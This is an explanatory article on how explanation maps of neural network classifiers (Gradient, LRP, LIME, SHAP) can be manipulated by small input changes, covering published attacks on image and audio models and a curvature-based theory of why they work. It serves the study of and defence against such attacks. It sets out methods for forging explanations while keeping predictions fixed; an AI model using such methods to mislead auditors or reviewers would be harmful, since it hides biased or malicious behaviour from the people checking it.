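# Manipulating and evaluating explanations of neural networks under adversarial pressure

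## What an explanation of a prediction is, and who might falsify it

A neural network classifier returns a label and a set of scores, but no reasons for them. Explanation methods try to supply the reasons. Given a trained network and one input, such a method assigns a number, called relevance, to each feature of the input (each pixel of an image, word of a text, or permission that an Android app requests) to express how much that feature counted towards the prediction. Together, these numbers form an explanation map. For images, people usually view the map as a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

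Such maps have exposed faults in models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. Developers also use explanations to debug models, reviewers use them to check whether a model relies on sensitive attributes, and some security tools search the maps for hidden patterns that an attacker has planted in a model (Noppel, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*).

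All of these uses assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network uses. Some people have reason to make it unfaithful. A malware author would want the map to point the analyst to the wrong part of a file, and a lender with a discriminatory model would want its maps to show only income and debts.

### Classifiers, gradients and two activation functions

A classifier for $K$ classes takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, returns $K$ scores, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most explanation methods work only on the score of the predicted class, written here as $g(x)$.

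The gradient of $g$ at $x$ is the list of partial derivatives $\partial g/\partial x_i$. Each entry measures how fast the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and all other features stay fixed. Training a network also uses derivatives, but with respect to the network's parameters, which stay fixed when we compute an explanation.

Inside the network, each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum $z$ through an activation function. The common choice is ReLU,

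$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

whose slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$, with a sharp kink at zero. A network of ReLU units is therefore linear in pieces: within one piece the gradient is constant, and at the border to the next it jumps. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how sharp the bend is. With $\beta = 1$, the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 4.4 units of $z$. With $\beta = 100$, it does so over 0.044 units, and the curve is hard to tell from ReLU. But at any $\beta$, softplus has a well-defined second derivative everywhere, while the second derivative of ReLU is zero wherever it exists. This difference matters because the second derivative describes how the gradient, and with it a gradient-based explanation, changes as the input changes.

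### Methods that use the network's parameters

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) divides explanation methods by the access they need. White-box methods use the network's internal parameters. Black-box methods only query the model and look at its outputs, so they also work on a service that somebody else runs.

The simplest white-box method, Gradient, takes the gradient itself as the explanation map. Gradient × Input multiplies each entry by the value of the feature:

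$$h_{\text{Grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}(x), \qquad h_{\text{G×I}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}(x),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature.

A linear model small enough to work by hand brings out the difference. Suppose a toy malware detector looks at three things: the number of network calls an app makes ($x_1$), whether the app carries a valid signature ($x_2$), and whether it asks for permission to send text messages ($x_3$). Its score for "malicious" is

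$$g(x) = 0.5\,x_1 - 2\,x_2 + 3\,x_3 - 1.$$

An app with ten network calls, a valid signature and no text-message permission is the input $(10, 1, 0)$, and its score is $5 - 2 + 0 - 1 = 2$. Gradient returns the weights, $(0.5, -2, 3)$, which are the same for every app. The largest entry belongs to a permission that this app does not request. That entry correctly describes sensitivity, since requesting the permission would raise the score by 3, but it poorly explains why this app scored 2. Gradient × Input returns $(5, -2, 0)$. The network calls raised the score by 5, the signature lowered it by 2, and the absent permission had no effect. These entries sum to 3, the difference between the app's score of 2 and the score of −1 for an app with all features at zero.

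Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that Gradient × Input gives the exact contribution of each feature in a linear model. This is not guaranteed for deep networks. Where the score is locally flat, the gradient is close to zero even for features that mattered a great deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$ to show how quickly methods diverge once features interact. The score there is 1, but Gradient × Input gives each feature a relevance of 1, so the relevances add up to twice the score.

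Integrated Gradients repairs the sum. It compares the input with a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a vector of zeros, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line between the two:

$$h_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\left(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\right)}{\partial x}\, dt.$$

The relevances now sum to $g(x) - g(\bar{x})$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, typically between 20 and 300. In the product example, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, only the second feature changes along the path, so the result is $(0, 1)$. Sarpong and Commey regard each answer as valid relative to its baseline. That is fair as mathematics, but it means whoever produces the explanation has some freedom to shape its content before any attack begins.

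Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output and works backwards. The output unit holds all the relevance at first. Each layer then passes its relevance to the layer before it, in proportion to what each earlier unit contributed. In its basic form the rule is

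$$R_j^{(l)} = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k^{(l+1)},$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. If a unit with relevance 8 received a contribution of 3 from one unit and 1 from another, those two get 6 and 2. The shares always add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

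$$\sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} \quad \text{for every layer } l \text{ below the output}.$$

This is LRP's conservation rule. It fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the features, which depends on the variant of LRP. Dombrowski and colleagues, for instance, count only positive weights in most layers and start with a relevance of 1 at the predicted class.

### Methods that only query the model

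LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, replaces the network near one input with a model simple enough to read. For an image, it first groups the pixels into patches of similar colour. It then makes many copies of the image with random patches greyed out, queries the network for its score on each copy, and fits a linear model $u(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the answers. Here $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is grey. Writing $x_z$ for the altered image, LIME minimises

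$$\sum_z \pi_x(x_z)\left(g(x_z) - u(z)\right)^2 + \Omega(u), \qquad \pi_x(x_z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The factor $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega$ keeps the model simple, in practice by capping the number of patches with a nonzero coefficient. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the relevances. Each explanation takes about 2,000 queries by default, according to Noppel.

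Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put the same kind of linear model on a different footing with SHAP. They borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. The features are the players and the score is the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values and all the others take reference values. The relevance of feature $i$ is then

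$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

with $N$ the set of all $d$ features. In words: let the features arrive one at a time in random order, note how much the score changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. In the product example with zeros as the reference, the score stays at 0 until both features are present, so whichever comes second earns the full 1. Each comes second half the time, and the result is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. For the toy malware detector, SHAP with the same reference gives $(5, -2, 0)$, in agreement with Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients.

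The exact formula needs the score for all $2^d$ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A common workaround, KernelSHAP, runs a regression like LIME's on a sample of subsets, without the simplicity term and with the weights

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d - |z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features present. With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a subset of two gets 0.125. KernelSHAP thus leans on inputs with nearly everything removed as much as on inputs with nearly everything intact, whereas LIME favours those near the original. Both methods judge the network partly by its behaviour on inputs with pieces missing, which seldom occur in practice.

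### Measuring how far apart two maps are

Researchers need a measure of similarity between maps to claim that an attack changed an explanation or that a defence restored it. Dombrowski and colleagues use three, and much of the later work uses the same ones.

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences between corresponding entries of two maps $a$ and $b$, so identical maps have an error of 0:

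$$\mathrm{MSE}(a, b) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2.$$

The mean squared error between the toy malware detector's two maps, $(0.5, -2, 3)$ and $(5, -2, 0)$, is 9.75. This error depends on the scale of the maps. Dombrowski and colleagues rescale every map so that its entries sum to one. The average entry for an image of 224 by 224 pixels is then about 0.00002, so even unrelated maps can have a tiny error.

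The Pearson correlation coefficient ignores scale. It divides the covariance of the two maps by the product of their standard deviations:

$$\mathrm{PCC}(a, b) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a, b)}{\sigma_a \sigma_b}.$$

A correlation of 1 between two explanation maps is perfect, 0 means no correlation, and values near −1 mean that one map is high where the other is low (*There is More to Attention*, 2025). The two toy maps have a correlation of only 0.28, although both are correct outputs of standard methods for the same prediction. A low correlation is therefore a sign of tampering only if both maps come from the same method with the same settings.

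Neither measure takes account of where a pixel lies. The structural similarity index (SSIM) does, since it compares small windows of the two images and averages the results. Within a window it combines the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

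where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Because it responds to local shapes, researchers apply SSIM both to heatmaps and to the input images themselves, to check that a manipulated picture still looks like the original.

Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) report in their survey *SoK* that several authors would compare only the rankings of features, not their values, for example by counting how many of the $k$ most relevant features two maps share.

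### Where an attacker can interfere

All the methods above run on a finished model and compute the explanation separately from the prediction. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, attackers can exploit this separation because the explanation can disagree with the prediction. Their survey distinguishes three places where an attacker can interfere, and Noppel's dissertation adds a fourth by treating the training data separately.

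Input manipulation requires the least control. The attacker alters the explanation by making a small change to the input, either before submitting it or on its way to the model. Researchers usually require the change to be hard to notice, and express this as a limit $\varepsilon$ on its size, $\|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Other studies confine the attacker to a patch of the image, or require one fixed change that works on every input. Some attackers know the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it, while others lack this access.

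An attacker can also poison the training data and let the victim train the faulty model. Poisoning is a familiar way to corrupt predictions, but Noppel describes its use against explanations as largely unexplored. In a student project he reports, the attack worked in some settings, but only when the attacker altered every training batch. Using a different model of graphics card or a different order of batches stopped it.

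In model manipulation, the attacker alters the network's parameters to change its explanations while keeping its predictions on real data the same. The predictions must stay the same because a buyer or reviewer will test the model. Noppel defines this requirement in two ways. The looser definition allows the manipulated model's test accuracy to fall at most $\varepsilon$ below that of an honest model. The stricter one requires the two models to give the same label, right or wrong, on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.

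System manipulation means control over everything that outputs predictions and explanations, so the two need not come from the same model. An operator could make decisions with a biased model and take the explanations from an unbiased one that gives the same prediction in that case. Noppel counts this among the most powerful positions for an adversary, though not strictly above data poisoning, because the operator cannot alter training data that somebody else holds.

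### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to keep, change or ignore the prediction, and has the same three options for the explanation. Keeping both is not an attack. Noppel and Wressnegger name the first three combinations in the table, and Noppel adds the last.

| Type of attack | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | kept | changed | A biased lending model decides as before, but its maps show only harmless features |
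| Explanation-preserving | changed | kept | A malicious file passes as harmless, and its map gives no hint of tampering |
| Dual | changed | changed | A hidden pattern flips the label, and the map points to another part of the image |
| Explanation-only | ignored | changed | A saboteur wants to discredit the explanation tool and has no interest in the label |

Attackers who change the explanation also differ in how much they specify. An untargeted attack only has to produce a map that is far from the original one. A targeted attack has to produce a particular map, called the target explanation. Noppel uses the term semitargeted for attacks between these two, in which the desired map depends on the input, for example the original map with high and low relevance swapped. An attack that succeeds with any target the attacker chooses is more worrying for people who rely on explanations, because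 the attacker can copy the original map of another image, which is plausible by construction. An untargeted attack may produce a map that looks like noise and arouses suspicion.

### Where the research came from

Two German groups did much of the early work. The machine-learning group at TU Berlin helped invent explanation methods that it later attacked. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both the 2015 paper that introduced LRP and the 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues, which showed that small input changes can make LRP and other explanation maps match almost any target. The second group, from computer security, consisted of Alexander Warnecke, Daniel Arp and Konrad Rieck at TU Braunschweig and Christian Wressnegger in Karlsruhe. They drew up criteria for choosing an explanation method for tasks such as malware detection, and relied partly on the Berlin results for robustness against attackers.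 Wressnegger later co-wrote the 2024 survey and supervised Noppel's dissertation.

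## Changing the explanation by slightly changing the input

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small to see can make an image classifier return a wrong label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used the same kind of change to leave the label alone and alter the explanation. They looked for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and an unchanged label},$$

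where $D$ measures how far apart two explanation maps are. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to every pixel separately, so no pixel may move by more than that amount.

### Disrupting the map

At each step, the search computes how $D$ depends on each pixel, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases $D$, and limits each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$. After 300 steps, the attacker keeps the version with the largest $D$ among those that still have the original label. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. One reduces the relevance of the pixels that originally had the most, and another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible. The last adds relevance to a region that the attacker picks, so the attacker can partly steer the map. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck.

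They tested the first two attacks on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, using a small classifier called SqueezeNet. The maps came from Gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. The classifier's label for each photograph stayed the same. Both attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did, and Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods.

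Random noise also disrupted the maps surprisingly well. When Ghorbani and colleagues shifted each pixel up or down at random by 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. They note in an appendix that noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and only reshuffled relevance locally, which a person looking at a heatmap might not notice. Attacks on the centre of mass, by contrast, moved the visible focus. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a later paper by the Berlin group of Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), reports a similar sensitivity without any adversary. When the group added mild noise to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the correlation between the maps before and after fell much faster than the network's accuracy.

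Such results may not count against the explanation methods. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that they do not. In their view, the gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. Dombrowski and colleagues raise a related problem with attacks that keep only the label fixed. The network's scores can still change, so the new map may accurately show which pixels affected the output. Ghorbani's team reports no significant change in confidence, but Dombrowski's team writes that such attacks often change the output considerably. An attack that keeps the whole output fixed avoids this disagreement.

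### Copying a chosen map

Dombrowski and colleagues designed their 2019 attack in this way. They start from an image $x$ and a target explanation $h^t$, and look for a manipulated image $x_{\text{adv}} = x + \delta x$ that meets three conditions:

1. The output stays approximately the same for all classes. With $p(x)$ for the list of all class probabilities, $p(x_{\text{adv}}) \approx p(x)$.
2. The explanation is close to the target, $h(x_{\text{adv}}) \approx h^t$.
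3. The change $\delta x$ is so small that people do not notice it.

To find such an image, they minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\right\|^2 + \gamma \left\|p(x_{\text{adv}}) - p(x)\right\|^2.$$

The first term is the distance between the current map and the target. The second penalises any change in the output, with weight $\gamma$. Gradient descent on the pixels lowers this loss, and after each step the algorithm resets any pixel value outside the valid range. No term in the loss enforces the third condition, that the perturbation be small. It stays small because the search begins at the original image and moves in small steps, and the experimenters measure the perturbation's size afterwards.

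Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss, and for a ReLU network the first term often has none. For the Gradient method, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{\text{adv}}}\left\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\right\|^2 = 2\,H(x_{\text{adv}})\left(h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\right), \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

The entries of $H$ depend on the second derivative of the activation function, which is zero for ReLU except at the kinks. The first term of the loss is therefore flat between the kinks and gives gradient descent no direction.

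The remedy is to run the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. Consider a single unit whose input is $z = 0.2$. With ReLU, its slope is 1 and stays at 1 after a small change in $z$. With softplus at $\beta = 10$, the slope is 0.88 and rises by about 1.05 per unit of $z$, so the attacker can compute which way to push. At $\beta = 100$, that rate is only about 0.0000002. Raising $\beta$ therefore makes the copy closer to the real network but weakens the signal the attacker needs. Dombrowski and colleagues raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during the search for every method except LRP, whose rules do not depend explicitly on the second derivative. They report slightly better results from this schedule but do not consider it essential. They test the finished image on the original ReLU network, so the success does not depend on the substitution. Ghorbani's team had already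 used softplus for the same purpose.

### The 2019 experiment

The main test covered six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. Four of them were Gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP. The other two were Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero while passing the gradient back through the network, and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data before passing the gradient back. For each method, the attack ran on 100 randomly selected images. Each run used the explanation map of a second random image as its target, so an image of a dog, for example, received the explanation of a cat. The search took 1,500 steps for five of the methods and 500 for Integrated Gradients.

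Every image kept its classification. The median change in the output, measured as the length of the difference between the two output vectors, was on the order of 0.001 for all six methods.

Dombrowski and colleagues plot the similarity between each manipulated map and its target, with correlations on an axis that starts near 0.7 and SSIM values on one that starts near 0.6. Between the original and manipulated images, the correlations are around 0.99 or higher and the SSIM values are mostly above 0.9. The mean squared error between these images is below 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel typically changes by at most 3% of the full range. The manipulated maps closely resemble their targets, with some visible differences in the weaker cases, and the manipulated images are nearly identical to the originals. The team confirmed both results by looking at the pictures and published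 all runs so that others could check them the same way.

The evidence beyond VGG-16 is more limited. The attack also worked on the image classifiers ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, with scores comparable to those for VGG-16, but the team tested only the Gradient method on them. These runs needed 2,000 to 4,000 steps. DenseNet also needed a sharper softplus, with $\beta$ rising from 30 to 300, because at lower values the maps of the softplus copy did not resemble those of the real network. On CIFAR-10, the team attacked only LRP.

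### How arbitrary the target can be

The abstract of the 2019 paper states that explanations can be "manipulated arbitrarily". A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, first objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced a targeted attack, but raised the score after the authors explained the difference. The earlier attack can increase the total relevance in a region, whereas the Berlin attack reproduces a whole map pixel by pixel. This is an advance for an attacker because a copied map arouses less suspicion than a patch of relevance on a cloud.

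Still, the measurements do not establish that explanations can be changed "arbitrarily". In every scored run, the target was the map of another image, made with the same method on the same network, so at least one input was known to produce it. In the paper's opening figure, the target was a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated", and the attack reproduced it legibly. This shows that targets need not come from natural images, but it is one demonstration with no success rate. The paper's theorem about curvature limits how far a map can move, but does not guarantee that the map can reach any given target.

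The experiments also did not account for the sign of the relevance. The team summed the absolute values over the three colour channels to get one number per pixel, so the attack only had to match how strongly each pixel counted. The sign matters in other applications, such as when a loan applicant wants to know whether a debt counted for or against the application. These results don't show whether an attacker can flip the sign.

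The attack also requires the attacker to control the exact input, have the network's parameters to compute gradients, and know which explanation method the victim uses. That method must be differentiable, as another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out. The requirement for parameters matters most in practice, because companies that run classifiers as a service do not usually publish them.

### Attacks without access to the parameters

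Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2023), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, dropped this requirement. Their algorithm, AttaXAI, assumes a service that returns the class probabilities and an explanation map for every image sent to it. It minimises nearly the same loss as the Berlin attack, with the same weights on ImageNet, but estimates the slope from queries. In each round it draws $\lambda$ random variants $z_1, \dots, z_\lambda$ of the current image $\hat{x}$ from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, queries the service on each one, and computes

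$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda\,\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - \hat{x}).$$

This sum leans towards the variants with a high loss, so the attacker moves the image in the opposite direction. The method doesn't need a softplus copy of the network, because its random steps have a finite length and can therefore cross the kinks of a ReLU network and capture the jumps in the explanation map.

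The AttaXAI experiments used 100 image pairs for each combination of network and explanation method, with 50,000 queries per image. They covered four networks, two trained on ImageNet and two on CIFAR-100, and five white-box methods: Gradient, Gradient × Input, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. The label never changed. Gradient explanations were generally the easiest to forge. Guided Backpropagation was about ten times harder to forge than the others for VGG-16 on ImageNet, but it was among the easiest for Inception-v3, so a user could not rely on it to be safe.

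Forgeries are worse when the attacker lacks access to the model's internals. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, the error between the forged map and its target fell by about a third between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, from $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$ to $7.9 \times 10^{-10}$, while the error between the altered image and the original more than tripled, from 0.010 to 0.033. If both teams scaled their pixels alike, the final image error is over thirty times that in the Berlin experiment. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues describe the changes as barely noticeable, but concede that a smaller distance to the target does not always make a forgery more convincing. In many runs the match stopped improving after about 25,000 queries, which is still a conspicuous number if one customer sends them all about a single picture.

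*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, November 2025) describes an attack that needs much less computation. It alters the image in a single step, again using only predictions and explanations. The attack first finds the class that the network ranks second for the image, say "cat" for a picture of a dog. From a collection of cat pictures, it takes the one that the network classifies with the highest confidence, computes that picture's explanation map, and selects the pixel values with the most positive relevance. It then blends these values into the dog picture at the same positions, with a weight $\alpha$ between 3% and 15%.

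This attack disrupts the map without aiming for a target explanation. Pesce and colleagues measure success as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new maps, divided by the total absolute relevance of the old one. Two maps with equal totals and no overlap would score 200%. For comparison, they added random noise to the same images. The table gives their results for DeepLIFT SHAP, a white-box approximation of SHAP, with $\alpha$ at 3% and changes in confidence in percentage points.

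| Network | Share of positive features blended in | Change in map: attack | Change in map: noise | Change in confidence: attack | Change in confidence: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ResNet-18 | 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-18 | 80% | 67.4% | 53.5% | 2.47 | 1.19 |
| ViT-B16 | 1% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| ViT-B16 | 10% | 71.9% | 31.5% | 1.08 | 0.18 |
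| ViT-B16 | 80% | 120.5% | 59.0% | 2.25 | 0.54 |

Pesce and colleagues write that their method significantly outperforms the noise. This is true for ViT-B16, a vision transformer that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another, but it overstates the results for ResNet-18, where noise does better at the smallest setting and nearly as well at the middle one. Much of the attack's effect on ResNet-18 seems to come from the general sensitivity to noise that Ghorbani's team had already seen. Stronger blending changes the maps more, but at a weight of 15% and with 80% of the features it also shifts the network's confidence by 13 to 17 points, which somebody checking the predictions might notice.

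### From pictures to sound

Nearly all of this work concerns photographs, where limiting pixel changes is a reasonable way to keep them hard to see. The same limit works poorly for sound, because whether people hear a change depends on the sounds around it. A loud tone hides a quiet one at a similar pitch, while a faint hiss in a silent passage is easy to hear. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) built an attack around this effect in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*. They study detectors that decide whether a song is real or AI-generated. The detectors work on a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and the explanation map marks the parts of it that mattered to the decision.

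Their loss has three terms. One rewards a map unlike the original, another penalises a change of the verdict, and the third penalises audible noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{audibility}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; 20\log_{10}|\mathcal{F}(\delta)| - T(x)\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}(\delta)$ is the frequency spectrum of the added noise, and $T(x)$, computed from the clean recording, is the level below which the music masks the noise. Noise below that level is not penalised. The attacker again needs the network's parameters, since the optimisation uses second derivatives.

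The team attacked LRP and Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse heatmap from the gradients at a late layer, on 100 recordings and three detectors. They did not test the altered recordings on human listeners, but software that predicts listener ratings scored the masked attack well. On one scale with a maximum of 4.5, its median score was between 3.8 and 4.4 depending on the detector, compared with about 2.8 for a standard attack that did not account for human hearing. Dense rock and electronic tracks were easier to attack than sparse classical and acoustic ones, which fits the idea that busy music hides more noise.

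It is harder to tell how far the maps moved, because Kitłowski and colleagues summarise the attacks by ranking the nine combinations of detector and attack. The detector AST was the most fragile, with a mean rank of 3.0, and SpecTTTra was the most resistant, at 7.8. VGGish, an older convolutional network, came between them at 4.2. Kitłowski and colleagues conclude that detectors based on attention, the mechanism behind transformers, are especially easy to manipulate. Their ranking only weakly supports this, since the most fragile and most resistant detectors both use attention. The ViT-B16 result in the EXIAA experiments suggests that transformers are more fragile, but it compares one transformer with one convolutional network.

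### Untested settings

These experiments attack only white-box explanation methods, which leaves out LIME and KernelSHAP. AttaXAI could in principle attack LIME, since it needs only the finished map. But LIME queries the model about 2,000 times per map by default, so an attack using 50,000 maps would require the service to run the model 100 million times to forge one explanation. The attacks also don't cover a service that keeps its explanations private. In that case, Vitrack Tamam and colleagues suggest preparing the image on a different model in the hope that the effect carries over, but they leave this to future work. Pesce and colleagues list video and images with several labels as open cases for their method.

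The experimenters also fed their altered images and recordings directly to the network. Real services often resize and compress uploads first, which may destroy a perturbation of 3% per pixel.

Inputs with few features are another gap. Ghorbani and colleagues found the maps of small CIFAR-10 pictures harder to disturb than those of ImageNet photographs. They attribute this to the smaller number of pixels, which leaves fewer tiny changes to add up to a large effect on the gradient. A credit application with twenty fields gives an attacker far fewer values to change. Kuppa and Le-Khac did attack explanations for tabular security data in 2020, without access to the model's parameters. But many features in security data are discrete, such as an Android app's permissions, so an attacker cannot change them slightly.

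## Why curvature lets small input changes move an explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) used differential geometry, the mathematics of curved surfaces, to explain why their attack works. Inputs that share an output form a surface, and the gradient turns quickly wherever that surface bends sharply. An attacker who moves along the surface can therefore change the explanation without changing the output.

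### Surfaces of equal output

On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way up is always at a right angle to it. The score $g$ of a classifier behaves in the same way. With two input features, the inputs that share a score form a line. With $d$ features they form a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions,

$$S = \{x : g(x) = c\}.$$

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels consists of 150,528 numbers, so $S$ has 150,527 dimensions. The Berlin attack also holds the outputs for all other classes fixed, which, with 1,000 classes, still leaves about 149,500 independent directions in which to change the image.

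The gradient $\nabla g$ is perpendicular to $S$. A small step $u$ changes the score by about $\nabla g \cdot u$, the sum of each feature's change times its gradient entry. A step along $S$ doesn't change the score, so this dot product is zero, which means $u$ and the gradient are perpendicular.

If $S$ is flat, the perpendicular direction is the same everywhere, and an attacker who stays on $S$ cannot turn the gradient at all. To study the curved case, Dombrowski and colleagues scale the gradient to length one:

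$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

This divides every entry by the same number, so it doesn't change how the features compare with one another.

### Curvature and distance along a surface

Someone who walks a distance $s$ around a circle of radius $r$ turns through an angle of $s/r$ radians. The circle's curvature is the turn per unit of distance, $1/r$. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A drinking straw is straight along its length and tightly curved around its circumference, and a saddle curves up in one direction and down in the other.

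At any point of $S$, one can choose $d - 1$ mutually perpendicular directions whose curvatures, the principal curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{d-1}$, completely describe the bending. If a small step along the surface has component $u_i$ in the $i$-th direction, then $n$ changes by $\lambda_i u_i$ in that direction, up to sign. The attacker therefore gains most by stepping in directions of large curvature.

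The geodesic distance $d_S(x, x')$ is the length of the shortest path between two points that stays on the surface. It can be much longer than the straight line between them. For example, suppose a hill has a contour line shaped like the outline of a peanut. Two points facing each other across the narrow waist are close together, but a walker who keeps to the contour has to go around one end to get from one to the other. The uphill directions at the two points are opposite. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that two images can likewise look similar but be far apart along the surface and have very different explanations.

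### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper has three conditions. The network uses softplus with parameter $\beta$. The part of $S$ within some chosen distance of the input $x$ is in one piece. On that part, the gradient is never shorter than some $m > 0$. Then for every other point $x'$ on that part,

$$\|n(x) - n(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_S(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d_S(x, x').$$

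Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the part, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $\beta$.

The proof first limits the second derivatives of the network. The slope of softplus lies between 0 and 1, and its second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. By the chain rule, every term in the second derivative of the whole network contains the second derivative of one layer's softplus, multiplied by slopes and weights. The matrix $H$ of second derivatives, known as the Hessian, therefore satisfies

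$$\|H\|_F \le \beta\,\tilde{C}, \qquad \tilde{C} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\prod_{l=1}^{k} \|W^{(l)}\|_F^2 \prod_{l=k+1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|_F\right),$$

where $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

The second step converts the Hessian into curvature. For directions within the surface, the rate at which $n$ turns is $H$ divided by the length of the gradient. (The length of the gradient also varies along the way, but that effect points along the gradient and drops out.) Third, the squares of the principal curvatures add up to the squared norm of this matrix, so no single one can exceed the norm:

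$$|\lambda_{\max}| \le \frac{\beta\,\tilde{C}}{m} = \beta\, C.$$

Along the shortest path on the surface from $x'$ to $x$, the vector $n$ turns at a rate of at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$, so its total change is at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the path.

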